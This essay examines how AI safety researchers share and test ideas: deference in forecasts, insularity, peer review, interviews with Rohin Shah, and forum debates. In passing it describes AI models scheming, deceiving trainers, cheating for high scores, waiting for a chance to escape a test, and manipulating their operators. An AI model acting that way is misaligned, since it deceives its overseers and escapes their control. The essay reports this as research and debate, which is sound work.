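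Some academics stop listening to AI safety researchers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that people used to be suspicious of the field, as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that unsubstantiated claims on the site lead some established academics to conclude that its users are confident but know nothing. One reader commented on the Transformer article that insularity also makes researchers bad at addressing the public, because people who talk mostly to each other never learn to explain themselves to anyone else.

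Outsiders can also miss a disagreement because everyone uses the word "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. In the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, safety includes preventing discrimination and having independent institutions audit companies. In California's bill SB 1047, it mainly means preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe in one sense and not in the other, so an official who hears that "safety researchers" support a measure has to ask what they want it to prevent.

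### One opinion counted several times

Insiders hear far more of the reasoning, but they can easily miscount how many people did that reasoning. Suppose Maya joins a research office. She thinks a certain line of work has a 20% chance of being hopeless (odds of 1 to 4), and that a specialist is three times as likely to call it hopeless if it is as if it isn't. In her first week, three colleagues tell her it's hopeless.

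If the three reached this view independently, she should multiply the odds by three for each of them, which gives 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%. But if all three heard it from Ana and never examined it, they have passed on a single opinion, so she should multiply by three only once. That gives 3 to 4, or 43%. If two of them had then looked into the question themselves and each found a little extra support, worth a factor of 1.5, the probability would be 63%.

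Maya could find out which case she is in by asking each colleague where the opinion came from. If nobody asks, even Ana, the source of the opinion, can be misled. She hears a month later that everyone in the office considers the work hopeless, and becomes surer of a view that only she has examined.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level) as independent when everything they knew might come from the same ten or so people. He feared that one result was overconfidence.

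The size of the effect depends on how many people copy each forecaster. If a share pᵢ of the group copies forecaster i, and independent forecasts would have a standard deviation of σ, then

standard error of the group's average = σ√(Σpᵢ²)

Suppose 200 people forecast the year in which AGI arrives, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years. If all 200 worked independently, the standard error of their average would be about 0.7 years. If they copy ten forecasters in equal numbers, it is 3.2 years. If half of them copy the same person and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it rises to 5.3 years, which makes the average less precise than that of four independent forecasts. This calculation assumes that the original forecasters don't share a bias, which would make the average even less accurate.

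Clarke also ran a survey in October 2022 that asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The 91 forum users who answered most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together. A respondent who named those three may have felt well supported while relying largely on one line of argument.

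The survey is now mainly of historical interest because respondents answered it before ChatGPT came out. They were also self-selected, and Clarke didn't ask how much weight they gave to each person's views. Some may have claimed an independent view because it is respectable to have one. One LessWrong user admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had heavily influenced even the views that felt like their own, and that they would have trusted those numbers less if they were seeing them for the first time. So there is fair evidence that a few people's forecasts widely influenced these forums, but the survey can't show that anyone became overconfident as a result.

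Clarke's remedy is easy: people should say how they arrived at a forecast. They might say, for example, that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model and haven't decided whether they accept its assumptions. A commenter in a newer discussion, *Broad Timelines*, does something like this. They give a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They add that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen their forecast by much.

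Agreement within the field can also come from who chooses to join it. Suppose 100 students read an introduction to AI risk and it convinces 30 of them. Twenty of those 30 join the field, along with two of the other 70. About nine in ten of the people who joined agree with the introduction, though it persuaded fewer than a third of its readers. The students who didn't join might have had the best objections, but nobody in the field hears them. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges the same selection bias in its 17 interviews, since everyone it approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

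### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, examined this kind of agreement from outside with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is, roughly, the practices a group uses to produce and accept knowledge.

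The research began in 2022. Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team started from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed and which closed when his exchange collapsed that year. The team then analysed four activities through which the community forms and spreads its ideas. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists these as online community-building (through forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

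They concluded that several groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one community, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on forums. At each step she meets more people who share the same premises. The researchers expect the community's ideas to keep shaping public debate about AI because its members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

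In interviews, Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors accepted the fund's money without looking into the ideas behind it. She said that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Hiding such a link would make double counting harder to detect, since an outsider could mistake two connected organisations for independent ones.

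The study documents how the community recruits and publishes, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of unusual insularity. A team that starts from a fund with a strong outlook will naturally find people who share it. The researchers also chose not to study other communities in depth, so readers can't tell whether safety researchers are more closed than, say, economists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly kept to their own group, with only fragile links between the two. The finding doesn't establish what harm this separation does.

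Ahmed and her colleagues also argue that people need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims. This matters much less when readers can check an argument themselves than when they have only heard that experts accept it. In the second case, almost all the evidence they have is who those experts are and who taught them.

The paper drew little response from inside the field. A link to it on LessWrong drew three comments, none of which discussed its argument. One reader complained that the introduction never reached the main point. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats a list of four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The LessWrong response looks like disengagement. *Studying People to Study AI* also reports that the field has since broadened in response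 to such criticism, taking in subjects such as technical AI governance.

The law professor Frazier (2024) points out in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that people who worry about AI come from many countries and professions, and that some of them build it and would lose money from regulation. He thinks this diversity protects the community from being dismissed as insular. But he counts people who may never have called themselves members, and they are the least likely to see a private draft. A community drawn from many countries can also be insular if its members have all read the same few books.

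### The dispute over peer review

In the Overthink interview, Ahmed complained that people post research on forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because the subject feels urgent. If the first post contains a mistake, all the work built on it may repeat that mistake before an unsympathetic reader sees it.

Transformer makes a similar case using interviews. Krueger's contacts outside universities told him they didn't publish in machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, were too busy, and didn't want to. The article also cites a team that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The team says that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that people worried about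 rogue AI may be too ready to see scheming. They want more rigour because they take the risk seriously.

Defenders of the forums say peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewers are also unpaid, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Researchers across machine learning now post papers before peer review, so safety researchers are less unusual in doing this than their critics suggest.

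The delay isn't a good reason to avoid review, though, because an author can post a paper before submitting it. The main burden is the work of writing in an academic form and answering reviewers. In return, the author gets a critic she didn't choose. Forum comments can be faster and more detailed than a review, but most come from people who already find the subject worth reading about. In *Against EA community received wisdom*, a technical safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% says the effective altruism community is wrong about how useful peer review and its own forum are for finding the truth.

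Reviewers can be biased too, as the critics' own experience shows. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf assembled from work that had been hard to publish. They told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had objected to papers for naming power as a problem, or for being negative about the computing community. For the special issue, the authors reviewed each other's papers in a process designed to be supportive. Safety researchers could give a similar reason for building their own forums, since most academics used to consider alignment "very fringe", in Krueger's words.

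Company approval can distort the published record more than a lack of reviewers does. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company. If they are accurate, an outsider who reads every paper from the company will still get an overly optimistic picture. Peer review can't correct this, because reviewers can't see research that was never written up.

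### What a small circle gains

Insulation has benefits besides quicker conversation. When few academics took alignment seriously, a small group could work on it for years without convincing a hostile reviewer that the subject existed. Deference can also help a team of six get more done, if it accepts one forecast about timelines and stops arguing about it. Clarke noted that the field needs groups doing serious work under different assumptions about timelines. Deference serves that need only if the teams choose different forecasts, which is unlikely if they all copy the same few people.

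Some insiders think their record justifies confidence. One Effective Altruism Forum post is titled *The AI people have been right a lot*. A commenter there doubted that the community deserves much credit for bringing AI risk to public attention, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984. Comparing insiders' date-stamped predictions with those of informed outsiders would be a fairer test of the insiders' record.

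AI safety also needs less shelter than it used to. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Many more people could now check an argument like Ana's, but most of them will never hear it from her in person.

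## Recording speech in interviews and notes

Strangers could hear Ana's argument if somebody recorded her explaining it. An interview takes about an hour of her time rather than the 20 a write-up would need, and the interviewer can interrupt when she skips a step that only specialists find obvious. But other people decide what to ask, what to cut and how to summarise the rest, and each decision can change what readers think she believes.

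AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) is a good case to study because the transcript, summary, accompanying post and Shah's later corrections are all public. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, spoke to Shah on 6 August 2019, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley.

### Choosing the speaker and the questions

Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts and Sara Haxhia, an independent researcher, interviewed Shah. They were particularly interested in sceptical arguments and in reasons to think AI would be safe by default. Seeking out optimists is a good way to collect reasons for optimism, but it can't show how many researchers share them.

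Bergal said at the start that they hadn't really planned how to talk to people, which left them free to follow up on surprising answers. Shah said he couldn't really imagine AI causing human extinction without deceiving anyone. When Bergal suggested a system that pursued the wrong goal without modelling people, Shah replied that people would turn it off. He then gave an exception himself: people might slowly cede power to AI systems that did things better, and lose control of the future without any deception. In the summary, AI Impacts wrote only that extinction from misaligned AI would almost certainly involve deception, so the exception appears only in the transcript.

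An interviewer's questions can also suggest answers. Shah predicted that more powerful AI systems would be easier to understand because they would use concepts similar to ours. Long suggested some of these concepts, then apologised for not letting Shah list his own. Bergal later warned that she was about to put words in Shah's mouth and summarised his view for him, but the transcript at least shows who said what first.

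When Bergal asked why AI systems would use human concepts, Shah called the idea an intuition "that I hope to describe in a year". He would probably have left it out of a paper, since he had little argument for it yet. The interview recorded both the idea and his warning that it was still undeveloped.

### Consent, editing and release

When AI Impacts spoke with Shah, it had no plan to publish the conversation. It got his permission afterwards, transcribed the recording and lightly edited the text for concision and clarity. Shah later explained that he had tailored his words to an audience of three and taken less care to be broadly understandable.

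A speaker who knows in advance that strangers will listen can define her terms, but may also be more guarded. The best compromise is probably for the interviewer to ask permission to record before the conversation, and permission to publish after the speaker has read the transcript. The speaker can then talk freely and cut sensitive parts, such as a story someone told her about his company's model, before publication.

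One reader found transcripts taxing and asked for the audio. According to the comments under Bergal's post about the interview, AI Impacts refused because it wanted to let people edit what they had said, which it couldn't do with a recording. Readers can search and quote the transcript, but it omits Shah's tone and pauses, which can show how sure a speaker is. They also can't tell what the editors changed, apart from one bracketed note that Shah asked AI Impacts to add about which risks he had in mind.

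### What happened to the 90%

Bergal asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well by default, without additional safety research by people like them. Shah said it felt like "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". He worried that 90% was far too confident, because nobody can predict the future, but said it still felt more like 90%.

In the summary, AI Impacts called this estimate "extremely rough" and said Shah had made it before taking other researchers' opinions into account. It also narrowed the claim to a 90% chance that, even without further intervention by current longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future), advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". This claim would still be true if a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule the world, though few people would say that things had gone well.

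Bergal's post dropped these qualifications. She wrote that Shah had reported "an unusually large (90%) chance" that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. A commenter objected that she gave no evidence that 90% was unusual among safety researchers, and argued that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty to motivate someone to join the field. The commenter feared that readers would conclude that high-status people considered catastrophe very likely, and copy them. Bergal answered that this was her impression from conversations, largely with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI. Shah had the same impression of researchers there. The post made Shah's private reasoning public, but outsiders couldn't check its comparison of him with other researchers.

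Another commenter noticed that the question, the summary and the post described three different outcomes. Shah pointed to the bracketed note, which limits the interview to risks from AI systems pursuing goals that aren't ours. The commenter had searched the transcript for the summary's phrase about adversarial optimisation and missed the note, which uses other words.

Shah also advised people not to take the number too seriously. At another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. He later compared his estimate with the philosopher Toby Ord's, which put the risk at one in five if people develop AGI this century. Shah's figure of one in ten was the risk if longtermists did nothing. If their work halved the risk, his figure would be one in 20, a quarter of Ord's. He thought this difference was small given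 how uncertain both estimates were.

Shah's timelines also changed between versions. He first said that AGI within two decades, using essentially current techniques, was plausible, "maybe 50% or something". When the interviewers asked directly, he lowered this to 30 or 40%. AI Impacts' summary gives a 50% chance of AGI within two decades and, if that happens, a 30 to 40% chance that it will come from current techniques. Multiplying the two gives only 15 to 20%. Bergal's post gives 50% for AGI through one particular kind of training. None of these versions grossly distorts his view, but their figures differ by a factor of about three.

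The transcript also contains a more informative number, Shah's estimate of about a 70% chance of doom, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human ability in a week. Taken literally, this means he gave such a jump at most a one-in-seven chance, because anything higher would push his overall risk estimate above 10%. He was even less confident in the 70% than in his other numbers. But it shows that gradual progress was a crux for him, so someone who expects a sudden jump can see why they disagree with him.

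Readers can misunderstand the reasons too. One commenter inferred that a superintelligent AI made of learned rules of thumb would be unlikely to plan far ahead, and became less worried about AI partly as a result. Shah replied that he expected such systems to plan very far ahead, as people do, and that his optimism didn't depend on their failing to. The misunderstanding came to light only because readers could comment.

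### Shah's views in 2023 and 2025

Shah later joined Google DeepMind, where he now leads work on AGI safety and alignment. In 2023 he discussed the same question on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked him how likely AI was to leave humanity worse off. Shah set aside misuse and wider social risks, and said that for misalignment, any probability of things going badly between 1% and 50% seemed justifiable (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*).

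This doesn't show that he had become more worried, since 10% falls well inside the range. He also said that he had given more consistent numbers in the past because people asked him so often. He was repeating remembered figures without making a new estimate each time, so their consistency isn't good evidence that his view stayed the same.

Wiblin interviewed him again on 4 December 2025, according to Wiblin's post about the episode. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists the release date as 2 June 2026.

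| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025, released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's view of the risk | About 10% if longtermists do nothing more | Anywhere from 1% to 50% seems justifiable | Plausible, but not what he expects by default |
| Main reasons | Gradual progress lets people fix problems; AI becomes easier to understand; it won't have a neatly separate goal | Nobody has strong grounds for confidence either way | No argument for expecting catastrophe is compelling; many problems will show up in advance |

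The reasons in the table overlap a good deal. In all three interviews, Shah expected gradual progress and doubted arguments that treat AI as pursuing only one goal. In 2023 he added three weaker reasons for hope: people aren't very goal-directed, societies do coordinate on safety (planes rarely crash), and people specialise instead of becoming good at everything. He had written these in a comment in less than an hour and warned that they shouldn't change anyone's views much.

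In 2019 Shah put the most weight on gradual progress, and said that his point about separate goals mostly made him less confident in other people's arguments. By 2025 his emphasis had changed, and he began with the weakness of those arguments. For example, he told 80,000 Hours that companies could easily train AI systems to deceive them by accident, but that the training tasks would last perhaps a week or a month at most. He would therefore expect a model to learn to cheat for a high score at the end of the week, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He couldn't rule out that short-term deception would develop into long-term ambition.

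His views on understanding AI had also become more qualified. In 2019 he expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they grew more powerful, at least until they went well beyond human concepts. In 2025 he put more weight on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. He expected this to remain useful for about four or five years, and said models might eventually reason in ways people can't follow. The two views concern different methods and don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the 2019 interview would miss the time limit.

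The interviews also show how one of Shah's expectations turned out. In 2019 he thought it would be strange if people failed to notice an AI system deliberately hiding information, and he assumed they would then investigate. By 2025 researchers had published several examples of models that appeared to scheme. Shah had looked into them and thought most didn't resemble a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. Some seemed to be imitating a science fiction villain. The early signs he expected did appear, but researchers disagree about whether they are the warning he had in mind.

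A series of interviews also lets readers check a speaker's memory. Shah said in 2025 that new reasoning models hadn't shortened his timelines, because he had expected since at least 2019 that powerful AI would need reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding it. People often remember their old predictions as more accurate than they were, but the 2019 transcript supports him, since he said "Probably RL" when describing how somebody might train an AGI.

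Even long interviews leave gaps. The 2025 episode runs for two hours and 48 minutes, but the part on why Shah doesn't expect catastrophic misalignment takes less than ten minutes. Wiblin moved on because every episode would otherwise start to sound the same. Shah also declined to take on Yudkowsky's case, which he called a "very deep worldview". He said that whenever he argues against one part, its defenders turn out to have meant another. This is one of the disagreements outsiders would most like to follow, but it was too big to cover in a three-hour conversation.

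Wiblin's interview with Shah came out almost six months after it was recorded. In between, Anthropic rewrote the safety policy that Shah had discussed, and Wiblin had to insert a note. Shah couldn't respond to that change or to anything else that happened in those months, so it helps that Wiblin's post gives the recording date. The post also says that companies train models on tasks of "a week at most", which leaves out Shah's "maybe" and his mention of a month.

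### Single experts, samples and papers

An interview with one expert can't show how common a view is. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean held 17 semi-structured interviews, in which he asked everyone the same main questions but could follow up on individual answers. Many of the experts expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up and modified language model. The past mistakes they saw in the field included relying too much on theoretical arguments and being too insular. Seventeen interviews are enough to reveal disagreements that a newcomer might not know about, but far too few to tell whether 30% or 60% of the field holds a view.

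In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers from outside AI safety, most of whom had published at major machine-learning conferences, and put some of the main arguments about AI risk to them. About three-quarters said at some point that people would eventually build something like AGI, but they were divided over whether aligning it would be a serious problem. Gates published only 11 of the transcripts, without names. Interviews like these are better than a podcast for learning which objections are common among people who haven't joined the field. But Gates was also presenting a case, and a polite researcher may agree with more of it in conversation than in an anonymous survey.

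A host can also ask a researcher about a text. In AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Daniel Filan questions one of the researchers behind a long Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety. Listeners can compare the answers with the paper, and AXRP publishes a transcript. But the conversation starts from what someone has already written, so it will tend to miss ideas that were never put in a paper.

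Questions about a paper can bring out thinking that came after it was finished. Shah, the paper's first author, told 80,000 Hours that the team had since developed its ideas about treating an AI system as an untrusted insider. He described giving each AI agent its own identity and only a few permissions. The agent would have to justify every further permission in writing, and if it lied, investigators could use the justification as evidence.

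Wiblin also asked Shah about Zvi Mowshowitz's written criticisms of the safety report for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, including the way the company scored a hacking test. Shah explained that the model had solved one challenge by an easier route than the testers intended. Experts judged that it could probably have managed the harder route too, so the team counted the challenge as a success, and the model scored 11 out of 12. The report gave no figures for a second test. Shah said that the team was still building that test, but that it was good enough to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

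Wiblin replied that a cynic would find this awfully convenient. Shah answered that the report's main purpose was to record the company's formal decision that the model was safe, and less to let outsiders check its work. This explanation is useful to have on record, and Shah gave it because Wiblin had read the criticism and kept pressing. Shah couldn't say much about another complaint, on tests of how persuasive the model was, because a separate team had run them.

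Other researchers often credited Carl Shulman with ideas that he had explained to them in conversation. In two interviews in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel let him go through his reasoning for hours, from how AI might speed up AI research to how it might take over, and asked for the missing steps. Listeners get one person's whole chain of argument, which 17 shorter interviews can't provide. But an interviewer who is learning the argument as he goes will miss some of its flaws, so listeners have to find other critics themselves.

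These projects take a lot of work. The credits for the 2023 interview with Shah list a producer, three people for audio mastering and one for transcription. Wiblin and Harris also published highlights for people who didn't have time for the full three hours. Hardly anyone would put this much work into recording Ana's five-minute argument about a network without an exit.

### Notes on private talk

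Notes suit small arguments better. Raymond Arnold (Raemon) argued for taking notes in his post *Writing Down Conversations*. A related proposal is for researchers to hire a note-taker to sit in on their discussions. The usual objection is that anyone who understands the discussion well enough to take good notes could be doing more useful work.

To test this with invented numbers, suppose a note-taker sits through ten of Ana's half-hour conversations, finds one new argument and spends three hours writing it up. Ana then spends an hour checking the text, instead of the 20 hours she would need to write up the argument herself. If an hour of her time is worth five listener-hours, this saves her the equivalent of 95 listener-hours. The note-taker spends eight hours in total. Hiring one therefore saves time on this measure as long as an hour of the note-taker's time is worth less than about 12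 listener-hours, which is more than twice the value of an hour of Ana's.

The objection is therefore weak when the speaker is a senior researcher who would otherwise have to do the writing. It is stronger when the speaker would never have written anything, because the note-taker's eight hours are then extra work, or when only one conversation in a hundred contains anything new. A junior researcher who wants to learn the subject may be the best note-taker, since she would benefit from attending even when there was nothing to write down.

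Recording everything may save less work than it seems to. According to one report, recordings of meetups were of little use without transcription. A stranger is unlikely to listen to two hours of overlapping voices to find five useful minutes. Even with a transcript, somebody has to mark those five minutes and explain what the speakers took for granted.

Participants in a conversation can sometimes record it themselves in minutes. After the 2019 interview, someone with the initials DF discussed it with Shah in a private Slack channel, then posted parts of the exchange under Bergal's article. DF agreed that people would notice deceptive AI early, but thought they might wrongly believe they had fixed it, and that it would take only one person in charge of a big team to deploy it. Shah replied that shareholders, governments and colleagues would restrain such a person. They concluded that they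 disagreed, perhaps only slightly, about how likely this was.

Posting the messages also led to a correction. Shah had used "nuclear arms race" to mean the race to build the first bomb, while DF took it to mean the long build-up of weapons afterwards. Another reader gave evidence about how people use the phrase, and Shah agreed that he had probably been wrong. The messages were already typed, so DF needed only Shah's consent and a few minutes to divide them by topic before posting them.

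### Automatic transcription and AI interviewers

Software has made transcription much cheaper than it was in 2019. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate of a transcript is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. At 150 words a minute, an interview of two hours and 48 minutes contains about 25,000 words, so even a 2% error rate leaves around 500 mistakes.

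Most of the errors will be harmless, but the measure counts a missing "the" and a missing "not" equally. If Ana says that the trials "do not rule out a careful model" and the software drops "not", the transcript reverses her argument, but this counts as only one error. People make these mistakes too. A commenter on the Shah interview typed "don't think" instead of "do think", and Shah noticed only because the sentence as typed made no sense to him.

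Transcription software can also invent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the clips transcribed by OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when speakers paused for longer, and researchers who are thinking aloud pause a lot. The study tested Whisper in 2023, and newer systems may well do better. But an invented sentence is harder to catch than a garbled one because it reads well. Somebody should therefore check every number, name and negative against the audio before publication, and the speaker should read the rest.

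Language models can now conduct the interviews as well. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that a tool built on its model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. A human interviewer would struggle to hold that many conversations, and a model, unlike a questionnaire, can adapt its follow-up questions to each answer. But those professionals were describing their own habits and opinions. To record Ana's unwritten argument, an interviewer has to notice that she has skipped a step, which is harder for a model if the step isn't in any text it learned from.

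In a fair trial, a language model and a specialist would each interview the same ten researchers about their current work, with half of the researchers speaking to the model first. Other specialists could then read the transcripts, without knowing who had asked the questions, and count the arguments they had never seen in print. If the model's interviews contained at least half as many of these arguments as the specialist's, the model would be worth using to interview the many researchers who will never be invited onto a podcast.

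## Arguing in public on forums

Two researchers who argue in a public thread question each other much as an interviewer would. Each has a reason to notice when the other skips a step, and strangers can read both the questions and the answers.

Suppose Ana posts her test design on LessWrong, and Ben repeats the objection he made to her draft, that a patient model would pass up its one chance to escape. Ana again answers that the model remembers nothing between trials. Ben clarifies that he means waiting for a later chance within the same six-hour trial. Ana points out that there is no later chance, and Ben answers that the model doesn't know that. The crux is now whether the model will expect a second chance. They agree to test this by building a trial with two exits and seeing whether models ever ignore the first and take the second.

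This argument stopped halfway in the margin of Ana's draft. It is still unsettled in the thread, but now anyone can run the test. Each comment also has its own web address, so Maya can cite Ben's objection in her write-up, and her readers can check whether she described it fairly.

### Commenting as a research method

Dai thinks commenting can be a way of doing research as well as recording it. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he wrote that his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums, but that he was embarrassed to tell people who asked about his work as an independent researcher that he mostly commented on other people's posts. He recommended the habit to individuals who want to do better research. Whether forums are a good way for a field to communicate is a separate question.

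Someone who reads a post intending to comment soon notices what background she lacks and learns it to avoid asking a stupid question. Dai caught up with one line of research only because a contest made him want to take part. His replies to a single post often applied more widely, and he expanded some into separate posts. Following many threads at once also let him combine other people's partial ideas. He gave updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice he proposed, as an example. He admitted that commenting feels like play to him and that he may be an extreme outlier.

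One commenter broadly agreed but pointed out that in many fields ideas are common and nobody knows which ones matter. In such fields, researchers contribute most by showing that an idea works, which may take far more solitary effort than writing a comment. For example, people could estimate a city's population by discussing it on a forum, but they would learn much more from a census. The commenter still preferred forums for alignment, which seemed to lack ideas more than papers. Dai replied that he hadn't meant his advice for everyone, and that researchers could comment a little more without making it their main method. The case for solitary work has probably become stronger since 2019, because researchers can now test many ideas on capable models. It is weaker for problems that experiments may not reveal in advance.

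Another reader thought office chat offered most of the same benefits, which would explain why remote researchers gain the most from forums. Dai answered that a forum lets people follow many more lines of research than they would come across in one office. In the same discussion, John Maxwell recalled meeting a man from the Czech Republic who had probably read more words by Maxwell than by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Maxwell also warned that someone who only posts and never studies is likely to spread cluelessness.

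A post can stay in use for years. At least eleven later posts and comments link to Dai's, the most recent from September 2023.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

One early, long public argument about AI risk was the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to improve itself might very quickly become far more capable than people, an event he called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements by many developers.

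The record was still useful 13 years later. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for against Hanson. But he acknowledged that AI had become much more capable without improving itself. He thought he might have missed this possibility because, while arguing with Hanson, he had considered only whether he was wrong in the direction Hanson claimed. Hanson might judge the debate differently, but readers can compare Yudkowsky's assessment with what both men wrote at the time.

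A debate can give a misleading picture of what someone thinks is important, because people mostly discuss whatever their opponent doubts. Yudkowsky said he had talked so much about particular ideas because particular people got stuck on them, and that he would have explained different things to a different audience.

### The conversations of late 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares began a series of arguments with alignment researchers from other organisations in private chat channels. MIRI published the logs, which run to late November, on its own blog and several forums, and describes them as deliberately raw and almost unedited. The editors fixed typos, moved some messages and removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited. Participants could reply within minutes, which Shah had found much faster than writing long public comments, and anyone could read the published logs.

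The participants knew their discussion would be published, and this affected what they said. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, avoided geopolitics partly because he found public claims about it more sensitive. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest would make less sense without them. Ngo thought geopolitics was probably behind some of their disagreement, so the logs leave out part of the explanation.

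Ngo and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether people could build an AI system that was capable enough to prevent a catastrophe but not dangerous itself. Yudkowsky argued that such a system would have to search through possible futures for plans that lead to a chosen outcome. He called this "consequentialism" and thought it very dangerous by default. Ngo replied that a system might become superhuman at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that the skills have too much in common, and compared Ngo's idea to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

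Ngo then suggested a system that only describes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation as its hypothetical. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

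They did clear some things up. After one of the early sessions, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, though not of the details. Soares, who was moderating, asked him to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument, and was reassured that a misunderstanding he had feared hadn't happened. They also found a crux for Ngo, which was whether AI could make progress on alignment faster than people can without first becoming extremely dangerous. But they said fairly little about it, and Shah later wished they had focused on it more.

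Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to judge an abstract idea. Ngo wanted to know what consequentialism had correctly predicted in advance, because successful predictions would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, like asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful instead of checking whether the planets move as his equations predict. Ngo replied that calculus is defined clearly enough for people to see when it applies, and that he couldn't yet see this for consequentialism. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a participant quotes Ngo's view that more debate would probably run into the same disagreement. Ngo suggested that people instead try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive its conclusions, and then look for clearer cruxes.

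### Christiano's bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano thought people essentially already had the technology for it in systems like GPT-3, and that its impact would grow gradually and predictably as they scaled it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

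They looked for near-term events on which their predictions differed, and recorded one in early 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit" if Yudkowsky won. When someone's forecast gave the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival's did, the difference is one bit:

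log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no system had won, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men thought that outcome likely. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* worked out the same bet in play money, with each man starting with 1,000 units. If Yudkowsky won, he would end up with about twice as much as Christiano, but if Christiano won, he would have only 1.08 times as much as Yudkowsky.

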